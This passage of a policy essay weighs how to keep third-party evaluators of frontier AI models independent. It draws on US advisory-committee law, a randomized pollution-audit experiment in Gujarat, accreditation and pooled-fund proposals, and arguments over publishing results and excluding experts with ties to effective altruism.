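Most of these gaps would be easy to close in theory. An evaluator could list every job, fee or offer from an AI company in the past three years, and every large donor with its share of the budget. Epoch AI already publishes its donors' names and the amounts they gave, while METR publishes only the names. But Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator may soften a report to keep its access to the next model, and a disclosure form can't list access that a company has not yet granted.

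There is little evidence that disclosure changes decisions. In the FDA meetings that Public Citizen studied, nearly all the advisers who declared conflicts took part anyway. Disclosure costs little money, but it reduces evaluators' privacy and gives hostile readers a list of associations to quote. A public record of each evaluator's past verdicts would probably be more useful, because it would show how often the evaluator had called a model dangerous and whether later events supported those verdicts.

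### Balanced committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise US agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". Applying this rule to AI would address the complaint that the experts all come from one community, but it would be difficult to decide which points of view should be represented.

The Environmental Protection Agency has faced disputes for years over who advises it on standards. In 2021 its new head, Michael Regan, dismissed all seven members of the committee that advises on air quality standards and appointed a new committee, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Brief Opposes Exclusion of Industry Scientists From Key EPA Advisory Committee*. The foundation, an advocacy group, objected that the agency had shut out scientists from industry. Two scientists sued, alleging in *Young v. United States Environmental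 Protection Agency* (2022) that the agency had purged its panels to pursue climate policies that the earlier members had blocked.

Judges seldom enforce the balance rule, because its wording gives them no clear way to measure balance. One judge did enforce it in 2020, against a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. A committee made up entirely of effective altruists might lose in court for the same reason, but a nine-member committee with four effective altruists probably wouldn't.

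Reserving committee seats by profession is easier than reserving them by opinion. A government could reserve seats for people who expect AI to cause human extinction, people who think the idea is nonsense, and people who think it distracts from discrimination. But there is no obvious list of opinions to include, and the official who draws one up can leave out opponents. A committee that must include a hospital manager, a power grid engineer, a specialist in employment law and a statistician would contain varied opinions without anyone having to test for them.

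The law could also limit how many members share a funder, much as Congress limited accountants to two of the five seats on the board that inspects auditors. For example, no more than a third of the members might come from organisations that get over half their money from the same donor. Anyone could check compliance against published accounts.

Balanced committees are slower, and some members will understand the models less well than the people they replace. The act also covers only committees that advise the federal government, so it would not apply to METR or to the companies' planned Standards Authority.

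### The pollution audit experiment in Gujarat

AI developers choose who examines them, just as companies in most industries choose and pay their own auditors. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choices but noted that the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

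Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, an independent manager would use it to pay evaluators, and a lottery would determine who tests which model. Evaluators would then depend much less on philanthropists or the companies whose models they test.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested such a system with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year.

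The rules for auditors were already strict on paper. Teams needed science degrees and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

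The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
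3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors in that system had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as over the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% over it.

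| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors than re-checkers found a reading within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore got rid of most of the false reporting. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the change seems to be due to better incentives rather than better auditors.

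The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water and mainly at the dirtiest sites. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, which fits the regulator's usual practice of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

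The plants in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it had its own effect, but there was no randomized comparison for it. The old system was also so corrupt that there was much room for improvement.

Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, which comes from the researchers' own network. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, was much more critical of the scheme a few years later. Its *Other important issues* examined reports on 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated the unit's total air emissions, five of them incorrectly. The regulator had not pursued the missing data, the public could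 not read the reports, and the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts.

The national auditor did not test whether random assignment still kept auditors honest. But its findings suggest that choosing auditors well achieves little if the regulator doesn't act on gaps in their reports.

### What would carry over from factories to AI models

Gujarat's auditors were too lenient because the plants paid them, and Williams has a similar fear about AI evaluators. Sankar and Sacks fear that evaluators' beliefs will make them too strict, and assigning evaluators by lottery would not change those beliefs.

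If eight of ten eligible evaluators share an outlook, a lottery will pick one of the eight 80% of the time. If it then picks a different evaluator to re-check the work, both will have that outlook 62% of the time, and an accuracy bonus would reward the first for agreeing with the second. If only four of the ten shared the outlook, both evaluators would have it 13% of the time. A lottery therefore protects well against shared beliefs only if the eligible evaluators already have varied outlooks.

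AI safety is also harder to measure than chimney emissions. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, and the law set the limit in milligrams per cubic metre. A second AI team could repeat a hacking test, but would find it much harder to repeat a judgement that a model has no hidden goals.

There are also only a few frontier developers, and a new evaluator needs time to learn how each one works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need this kind of time to get started. But long assignments make evaluators friendly with the people they are supposed to judge. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, told Krywko that embedding auditors in AI companies was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gujarat limited an audit firm to three years with one plant, and a similar limit might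 suit AI.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled industry fund with an independent manager. Assessors would need good security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). If the five AI developers that signed the White House accord each paid $20 million a year, the fund would have $100 million a year, ten times CAISSI's budget.

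### Accreditation and the clearinghouse proposal

The White House accord doesn't define who may assess a developer. An accreditation scheme would specify this by setting minimum qualifications and independence rules for assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the most developed American proposal, proposes a federal body to oversee and accredit auditing firms. The body would also help finance new firms with fees from developers that opt in, and would assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary.

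This would address two parts of the charge, because new firms would widen the small pool of qualified people and the fees would make evaluators less dependent on a few donors. The experiment in Gujarat supports neutral assignment, but it also shows that certification alone does little to ensure honest reporting, since the auditors who filed false readings under the old system were all certified.

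The clearinghouse has two weak points. A developer that expects a bad result could decline to opt in, unless a law, an insurer or a government buyer gave it a reason to take part. Whoever writes the accreditation test also decides who enters the profession. Safety researchers could write a test that keeps out accountants, and accountants would be just as likely to write one that keeps out safety researchers.

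The accreditor would also have to judge a young science. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about evaluators' methods and independence. An accreditor can check fairly easily whether a firm depends on one client, but would struggle to check whether the firm's tests predict a catastrophe.

Auditing firms generally support rules for auditors. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assessments, wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work and to submit to independent quality reviews. She also wants standards that smaller developers can afford to meet. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the auditing firm A-LIGN, argues that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

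Both firms would gain if accreditation favored traditional auditing experience over experience with frontier models. Still, A-LIGN is probably right about undercutting. In Gujarat, auditors charged less on average than an honest audit cost to perform, so doing the work properly would have lost them money.

### Leaving the risk threshold to a public body

Another remedy is to have experts report what their tests found and let Congress or an accountable agency decide how much risk to accept. This takes away the experts' discretion that worries critics most, and it makes it harder for evaluators who expect catastrophe to set a standard that no developer can meet.

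For the virus trial by Hong and colleagues, the experts would report the two groups' success rates and the wide margin of error. A public body would then decide whether to release a model despite the uncertainty about how much it helps novices. American regulators of medicines and nuclear power already divide the work roughly this way.

There are two main versions. In Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, CAISI would decide whether a model is safe to release, as another part of the Commerce Department decides on export licences. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* would have the government set the outcomes that models must achieve and license competing private organisations to verify them. Companies would volunteer in return for a trusted label and more legal clarity. Fathom has campaigned for this approach and backed the California bill that would have tried it. If companies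 could choose their own verifier, they would have the same power that plants had over their auditors in Gujarat, so the scheme would also need a neutral party to assign verifiers.

Experts would keep some influence under either version, because someone has to design the tests. In October the contractor Scale AI published a test called DualChem to help government agencies judge chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a company partly owned by an AI developer is now supplying one of the government's tests.

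Evaluators' own expectations could also influence their conclusions. To limit this, the rule could require evaluators to report how many times more likely their results would be if the system were safe than if it were unsafe, for example 100 times, instead of a final chance of catastrophe. The public body would set the starting estimate of that chance and the threshold, and voters would know it was responsible for both.

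Politicians may avoid setting a numerical limit on risk, because a senator who votes to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe will have to defend that number. Voting for "reasonable" risk is much safer politically, but such vague wording would return the decision to whoever applies the rule.

Political control can also distort the measurements. The Associated Press reported that officials had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), this raised concerns about the centre's independence. A president who wants a model released might prefer that testers find no danger. Testers would need protections such as fixed terms and the right to publish results without permission.

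### Published reasons, appeals and replication

A standard could require whoever passes or fails a model to publish the criteria, the evidence and the reasons. The losing side could then appeal, and other researchers could repeat the tests. This would make hidden bias easier to find and let developers challenge requirements that are impossible to meet. In the glyphosate dispute, an American court was able to throw out the EPA's conclusion partly because the agency had published guidelines and then not followed them.

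The federal framework for reviewing frontier models allows none of this, because the administration keeps it secret. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to see it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they revealed very little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

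Publishing a full report on a dangerous ability may help someone use it. Dario Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from their reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving that right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". A second team with the same access could check each redaction, if the company did not choose the team.

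Keeping test questions secret can also be useful, because developers can't then train their models on them. In July NIST launched a platform that grades models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). But outside researchers can't check that data for bias. NIST could partly address this by publishing old questions when it replaces them.

Appeals would probably correct overly strict decisions more often than overly lenient ones, because a developer whose model fails will hire lawyers, while the people a dangerous model might harm usually won't know it passed. A fair rule would let someone else, such as a dissenting evaluator or a state attorney general, appeal a pass.

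### Whether to exclude experts with ties to effective altruism

A government could also refuse to appoint such people. The Commerce Department came close when it dropped Collin Burns, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. Exclusion is quick, and it might persuade some Republicans to trust the results.

It would also exclude many of the people with relevant experience. METR, whose staff the critics single out, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments in more detail than almost anyone outside the company. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the federal framework requires. But a company's own staff have an obvious reason to pass its model, and Boeing's experience shows the risk of letting engineers certify their employer's work.

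Other suggestions have similar problems. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models, but he runs one of those companies, and rivals might find fault too readily or trade favours. Booz Allen and other contractors already test AI systems, but they sell that service and would want the work. A former Trump adviser suggested John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, but he probably couldn't examine every frontier model himself. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team.

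The government would also have to define what counts as a tie. A rule against anyone with a grant from Coefficient Giving would exclude many people who have never called themselves effective altruists and miss some who have. The EPA tried something like this in 2017, when it barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. Federal courts ruled against the policy in 2020.

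Public money is the best answer to the shortage. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff and would develop ways to measure AI models. NTIA's *Increase Federal Government Role*, an earlier report from the Commerce Department, records requests for federal help with training and certifying auditors.

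If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including computing, CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for 20. A budget of $100 million would pay for 200, enough to train people from hospitals, banks and engineering firms as well as hire specialists. UK AISI, which has about eight times CAISSI's funding, has recruited from companies and universities, although its former chief scientist is now at Resolution, a Coefficient Giving grantee.

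Money alone would not guarantee variety, since a new laboratory that needed staff quickly would probably hire first from the training programmes that EA-linked donors built. It would have to deliberately recruit elsewhere and accept that some new staff would need a year or two to become useful.

A wider pool of assessors would not be enough if the system were badly designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group that belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, thinks outside assessors could bring a greater diversity of perspectives. But its article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could neglect the harms that most affect people and "do more to protect AI companies than people".

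A government can use the experts' knowledge and still keep some distance from them by limiting what they decide. A safety researcher who expects catastrophe could design a test for hidden goals, run it and explain the result to a committee. Neither the researcher nor the engineer who built the model would vote on whether to release it.
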